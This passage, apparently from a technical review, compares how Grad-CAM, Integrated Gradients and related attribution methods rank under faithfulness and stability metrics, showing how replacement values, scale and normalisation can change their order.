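Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to the same maps. The maps came from nine methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM++, and from three controls: random noise, a centred blob and an edge filter. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

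To compare two metrics, take every pair of maps and check whether both metrics favour the same one. If they agree on $p$ pairs and disagree on $q$, with no ties, Kendall's rank coefficient is

$$\tau=\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

Twelve maps make 66 pairs. A τ of 0.9 means the metrics rank 95% of the pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.2 means they do so for 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Two of the stability metrics, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, rank the methods in almost the same order. Max-sensitivity uses the largest change in the map, while average sensitivity uses the mean. The τ between their rankings was 0.91 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 1.0 for VGG16 on ImageNet, and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. Rankings from the faithfulness metrics are much less similar, and no pair was significantly correlated in all three settings. Even deletion by single pixels and deletion by patches were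 significantly correlated only on CIFAR-10 (τ = 0.79).

On ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any faithfulness metric and any stability metric. A strong trade-off between the two properties should have produced one, but a weaker trade-off could have gone undetected because there were only 12 maps and the correction for multiple tests was strict.

They then varied the replacement value on ResNet-50, using black, white and two kinds of random values. For pixel deletion, the τ between the rankings of methods under two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that about four in ten pairs of methods changed order. For deletion by 14×14 patches, τ always stayed above 0.85. A likely reason is that a patch hides its contents whatever its colour, whereas scattered black or white dots leave the rest of the picture visible and add different textures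 to it.

The replacement value also changes how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. One metric measures whether the class probability rises steadily as pixels are restored in order of importance. With white filling, its correlation with pixel deletion was −0.67, which may indicate agreement, since a high value is good on one metric and a low value is good on the other. With one of the random fillings, there was almost no correlation (−0.01).

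A reliable faithfulness metric should rank all three control maps at the bottom, but no metric did so on every network and dataset. On ResNet-50, both pixel and patch deletion gave random noise a good rank. Stability metrics can fail too. The local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge filter among the most stable methods, even though noise in an image creates new edges.

Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several replacement values. For some faithfulness metrics, including pixel deletion, they also advise comparing only methods with similar maps, because speckled maps usually score better. By that advice, pixel deletion is suitable for comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, but not for comparing either with Integrated Gradients.

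### Replacement values in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied the replacement value on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 scans, they tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++ or Integrated Gradients. The method closest to Grad-CAM in performance was gradient attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers and weights it by class gradients.

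Three of the fillings replace the pixels with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks the removed patches inside the transformer so they can't affect the result. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
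| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM leads with white and with the darkest value, gradient attention rollout leads with black, and the two tie under attention masking. They differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap, so the changes in which method leads may be due to chance.

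The random order's score changes much more. Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176 under attention masking but by only 0.008 with black. HiResCAM is clearly better than random under attention masking but slightly worse with black. Someone who used only black could conclude that none of these maps contains much information about the network.

The black results look like those of a network that has stopped responding to the scan. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every badly damaged scan, the average score would be 1/3 whatever those probabilities were, because they sum to 1 and Poolpol and colleagues average the scores over the three classes. With black, all four scores in the table are within 0.025 of 1/3. The black value they used lies outside the range of values in the test scans, so removing the first few patches may be enough to disrupt the network's predictions.

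Whether a map explains one class or all of them can also change which method leads. Some transformer methods produce the same map for every class. To compare these with Grad-CAM fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient methods that use absolute gradients and average the maps over all three classes. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 but hardly changed HiResCAM's, which went from 0.417 to 0.421. Grad-CAM therefore scores better than HiResCAM only when the map explains one class.

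The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the methods could rank differently on a more accurate model.

### Pictures the network has never seen

Removal tests generally suffer from distribution shift. For example, a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data. When the class probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar image, and the score doesn't separate the two.

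One remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), in which researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking in this test.

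That result is less damaging to the methods than it sounds, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. For the tumour detector that relies on a small cross, a faithful map ranks the cross first. After researchers remove the cross from every picture, the new network may learn to recognise the tumours themselves and be just as accurate, in which case the faithful map gets a poor score. Redundancy causes the same problem, because if either of two patches is enough to recognise the class, a new network can use the second when the first is missing.

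The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a dog exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. A precise map might then score worse than a vague one.

Researchers developed ROAD, a later approach, after finding that fixed replacement values can distort the results. ROAD keeps the altered image similar to those the network was trained on. One way to get realistic replacement values is imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings.

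Imputation should affect coarse and fine maps differently. Because neighbouring pixels are so alike, imputation nearly undoes the removal of scattered dots, but it can't restore the middle of a 32×32 patch nearly as well. Integrated Gradients might therefore lose part of its advantage on deletion, although that advantage did survive the blurred filling that Englebert and colleagues used.

Nieradzik and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, show that distribution shift makes the rankings from insertion and deletion less reliable. Instead of removing pixels, they use adversarial perturbations, which are changes computed to mislead the network. They tested 16 kinds of map and added control maps as a check. Their metric was the only one to pass all the checks, and it ranked SmoothGrad first.

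A short calculation suggests why an averaged gradient might win such a test. Suppose the tester changes every pixel in a set $S$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that lowers the class score. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, the score falls by about

$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|$$

For tiny changes, ranking pixels by their absolute gradients therefore lowers the score fastest. For somewhat larger changes, an average of nearby gradients may predict the effect better, as it did for the single ReLU. Integrated Gradients lacks this advantage because it collects most of its gradients far from the picture and multiplies them by each pixel's difference from the baseline.

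An adversarial test measures which pixels an attacker could use, which may not be the pixels that hold the evidence. When the output is saturated, for instance, no tiny change to the pixels lowers it, however much evidence they hold. In Englebert and colleagues' removal tests on VGG16, SmoothGrad did worse than Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion. The order may have changed from the adversarial test because the two tests measure different things, though the two studies also used different sets of maps.

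### Single pixels and whole regions

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) scores Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at two scales. The pixel-level test, faithfulness correlation, measures how well the attributions of the removed pixels predict the drop in the network's output. The region test replaces square patches with zeros in order of average attribution and takes the area under the curve of the drop in probability. A higher score is better because the curve tracks the drop, unlike in the usual deletion score.

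| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level correlation, range over 9 cases | −0.018 to 0.058 | −0.035 to 0.069 |
| Region deletion, mean over 24 cases | 0.606 | 0.597 |

Both methods look useless when tested at the pixel level. Caicedo and colleagues attribute this to the test, because single pixels are much smaller than the detail in a CAM map.

Suppose a map assigns 1 to every pixel in the left half of a picture and 0 to every pixel in the right half. If the tester removes 200 random pixels, about 100 of them come from the left half, with a standard deviation of only 7. The map predicts nearly the same drop every time, so it can't explain why some removals do more harm than others. If the tester removes a 14×14 patch instead, the total attribution removed is almost always either 196 or 0, so the map's predictions differ enough to test.

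However, coarse maps do not always give near-zero values. In the wavelet experiment by Kasmi and colleagues, a similar correlation was well above zero for both methods.

In the region test, Grad-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ in 19 of the 24 combinations of dataset and network, loses in four and ties in one, though its average lead is only 0.009. In the pixel test, Grad-CAM++ is ahead in six of nine cases. Those cases use only 20 to 50 pictures each and all the values are close to zero, so the reversal is probably not meaningful.

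The region score suits CAM methods particularly well because, for 224×224 images, its 32×32 patches are exactly the size of one cell in an enlarged 7×7 map. It also has no random-order baseline to set a minimum. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class and takes the main pattern in the feature maps, scored 0.572. Much of the 0.606 may therefore reflect finding an object rather than finding the evidence for a particular class.

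Caicedo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients only on tabular data, where its rank also depends on the metric. On nine datasets, it was first or joint first among three methods at predicting how much the output changes when one feature returns to its baseline, which is close to what it is designed to calculate.

It came last when the task was to recover the parts of a known formula, $|x_1|+x_2^3+e^{x_3}+\sin(2x_4)$, from a network trained on data that the formula had generated. It explained 92.2% of the variance in those parts, while the new method, NObSP, explained 98.9%. But if a network computes a sum of separate functions exactly, Integrated Gradients recovers each function exactly, apart from a constant:

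$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x)=(x_k-x'_k)\int_0^1 f_k'\big(x'_k+t(x_k-x'_k)\big)\,dt=f_k(x_k)-f_k(x'_k)$$

The shortfall must come from differences between the network and the formula or from approximating the integral with 25 steps. Any part that comes from those differences penalises Integrated Gradients for being faithful to the network.

### Comparing the methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the few steps from the last convolutional layer to the class score, whereas Integrated Gradients must account for every layer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele call Grad-CAM's task significantly easier and compare the methods at the same layer.

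They apply Integrated Gradients at the last convolutional layer by treating everything before it as preprocessing and attributing the class score to the feature maps instead of the pixels. They then test how well each attribution map locates an object in a 2×2 grid of photographs from different classes. The network had recognised each photograph with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so a map that spreads attribution evenly across the grid gets 0.25.

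Integrated Gradients did poorly on VGG11 and ResNet-18 when computed at the input pixels. Its positive attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. When computed at the last convolutional layer, it located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a later version of the study, reports the same trends on deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

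On ResNet-18, the formulas make this agreement almost inevitable. As on ResNet-50, the gradient of the logit is constant within each of the last feature maps, and it also stays the same all along the path. With a baseline of zero activation, Integrated Gradients gives each cell its activation times this constant gradient. Summed over the feature maps, the result is

$$\sum_k w_k A^k$$

which is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. The grid score counts only positive attributions, so the ReLU makes no difference. The result for VGG11 is more informative, because the layers that follow its last feature maps are not linear.

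Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps also closes the gap, without changing the layer. Rao and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients from the pixels of the 448×448 grids, then blurred the maps over windows of up to 257 pixels. On VGG11, the most blurred version located the photographs better than Grad-CAM did. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures. The unblurred maps evidently contained much of the same regional information as Grad-CAM's, but variation from pixel to pixel hid it.

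Integrated Gradients leads in a second test on the grids. The researchers gave each of the four photographs its own classifier, which received no input from the other three, so any attribution to those three is certainly wrong. Blacking out the other photographs would not guarantee this, because the shape and position of a blank area can still affect a network's output. The researchers also placed a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner.

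Integrated Gradients was almost perfect when computed at the input pixels. The gradient of the score is zero in a photograph that can't affect it, so the attribution there is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class because it applies one weight to the whole of each feature map, including the corner with no connection to the score. If the two photographs activate the feature maps equally, only half of the attribution falls on the photograph that affects the score.

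Neither test proves which method is more faithful. In the connected grid, the network may use features from another photograph, for example when two photographs show similar dogs, so a faithful map can score lower. The disconnected grid detects only attributions to photographs that cannot affect the output. A map could pass this test and still mark the wrong pixels inside the right photograph. Plain gradients also pass it as easily as Integrated Gradients does.

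### Distance measures and the reversal on Grad-CAM's stability

Grad-CAM was more stable than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 when measured with FASS, which relies partly on the order of the pixels. Kowsar and colleagues found the opposite using max-sensitivity, which depends on how much the values change. An example with maps of 100 pixels shows that this difference alone can reverse the result.

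In a hypothetical example, a broad map has one pixel at 1, 50 pixels at 0.6 and the rest at 0. A small change to the picture lowers the 50 pixels to 0.5. A sparse map has one pixel at 1, two at 0.3 and the rest at 0, and the change moves the two values of 0.3 to other pixels. Both maps keep their maximum of 1 and minimum of 0, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 has no effect.

The norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the broad map, it is $\sqrt{50\times0.1^2}=0.71$. In the sparse map, two pixels lose 0.3 and two others gain 0.3, so the norm is $\sqrt{4\times0.3^2}=0.60$.

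| Measure | Broad map | Sparse map |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the change | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Norm of the change divided by norm of the original map | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.33 |
| Overlap of the non-zero pixels | 1 | 0.20 |

The sparse map is more stable by the norm, although two of its three highest pixels have moved, and the broad map is more stable by the other three measures. Real maps are less extreme, but Grad-CAM maps are typically broad, while Integrated Gradients maps have a few large values and many small ones.

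The choice of metric is only a possible cause of the disagreement. The two benchmarks also differ in how they change the pictures and normalise the maps. Applying both metrics to the same saved maps would show how much of the reversal comes from the metric.

In LATEC, Integrated Gradients led on max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate but not on the relative measures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports a similar division between metrics. A measure of map noise had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, but a weaker correlation with relative input stability, the only one of the three metrics that adjusts for scale.

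However, a norm doesn't always favour Integrated Gradients. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) measured average sensitivity on 100 ImageNet pictures. Lower values again mean more stable maps.

| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.284 | 1.360 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.107 | 1.756 |
| VGG16 | 0.378 | 0.975 |
| ViT | 1.626 | 1.104 |

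Grad-CAM++ is far more stable on the three convolutional networks, but not on the transformer. Stassin and colleagues found that average and maximum sensitivity rank the methods almost identically, so taking the average can hardly explain the difference from Kowsar and colleagues' results. Normalisation could explain it. If the score divides the change by the norm of the map, the example gives 0.16 for the broad map and 0.55 for the sparse one. Two maps with equal norms and no pixels in common would then differ by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, close to the value for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50.

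The type of data can also determine the measure. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses rank correlation for tables, because it doesn't depend on scale, and SSIM for images, because pixel position matters. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a method's stability on tables can't be compared with its stability on images.

### Insertion and deletion as training targets

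Møller and colleagues train a network to do well on a chosen metric. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and gives every pixel a score. In each training step, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted.

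The insertion score is essentially the average class probability over all values of $k$, so the probability at a random $k$ gives an unbiased estimate of the score without computing the whole curve. Adding random noise to the pixel scores varies the rankings tried during training.

The next table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet images. Missing pixels are blurred for insertion and set to zero for deletion. Higher scores are better.

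| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.484 | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| VGG16 | 0.502 | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| ViT | 0.254 | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.506 |

Grad-CAM++ scores higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG16, clearly lower on the transformer and nearly the same on ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM, which is trained for the metric, leads on every network except VGG16, where Grad-CAM++ and three other methods score higher. Training for a metric therefore doesn't guarantee the best score on it. Ra-NEM predicts the ranking for a new picture from what it learned on other pictures, whereas RISE tests thousands of masks on the picture itself.

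A random order would not score zero in this table because the two tests use different fillings. In the sign-language study, the difference for a random order was 0.394. That network was much smaller, so the number doesn't apply here, but without a row for a random order, it is unclear how much of a score such as 0.397 comes from the ranking.

Using different fillings for insertion and deletion may also have changed which method leads. When both tests use the same filling on ConvNeXt, RISE beats Integrated Gradients with noise (0.266 against 0.138), zeros (0.267 against 0.191) and blur (0.198 against 0.160). With blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients leads, 0.332 to 0.253. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, which is true across the three single fillings but not for the combination in their main results.

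The training target also covers less than the usual pair of insertion and deletion scores. Møller and colleagues argue that insertion and deletion are equivalent when the filling is the same, but their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, while the usual test removes the highest-ranked first. In the four-patch image, training on insertion alone would not reward ranking the second redundant patch higher, although the usual deletion score depends on that patch's rank.

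A single ranking can't always be best at every step. Suppose a picture has three patches, A, B and C. The class probability is 0.9 when A and B are both visible, 0.5 when C is visible with at most one of them, and 0.1 otherwise. The order C, A, B finds the best single patch, while A, B, C finds the best pair, and both have an insertion score of 0.5. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking contains the best set of every size only if each best set includes the next smaller one. They acknowledge that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

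When a network is trained to raise a score, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The second network could raise the score by finding patterns of dots that happen to trigger the class on a blank or blurred image. Varying the filling during training makes this harder. On ConvNeXt, training with one filling or all three gave similar final scores, from 0.450 to 0.468, so the result doesn't seem to depend on exploiting one filling.

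Other metrics only partly confirm this result. On ResNet-50, when pixels are deleted from highest-ranked to lowest, the predicted class changes after an average of 16.8% of the image is gone for Ra-NEM, compared with 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. But this test also fills ranked pixels with zeros, so it closely resembles Ra-NEM's training. Ra-NEM's maps change when the classifier's weights are randomized, as they should, but this is hardly surprising because the second network then receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

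Ra-NEM was not trained for stability, so its stability result is better evidence than its insertion and deletion scores. Averaged over the four networks, its sensitivity is 0.152, the lowest of the nine methods, compared with 0.599 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.298 for Integrated Gradients. The method with the highest average faithfulness score is therefore also the most stable by this measure, which shows that a method can score higher on insertion and deletion without being less stable. Checking whether Ra-NEM's rankings reflect what the classifier used requires a test less similar to its training, such as a grid of photographs with disconnected classifiers.
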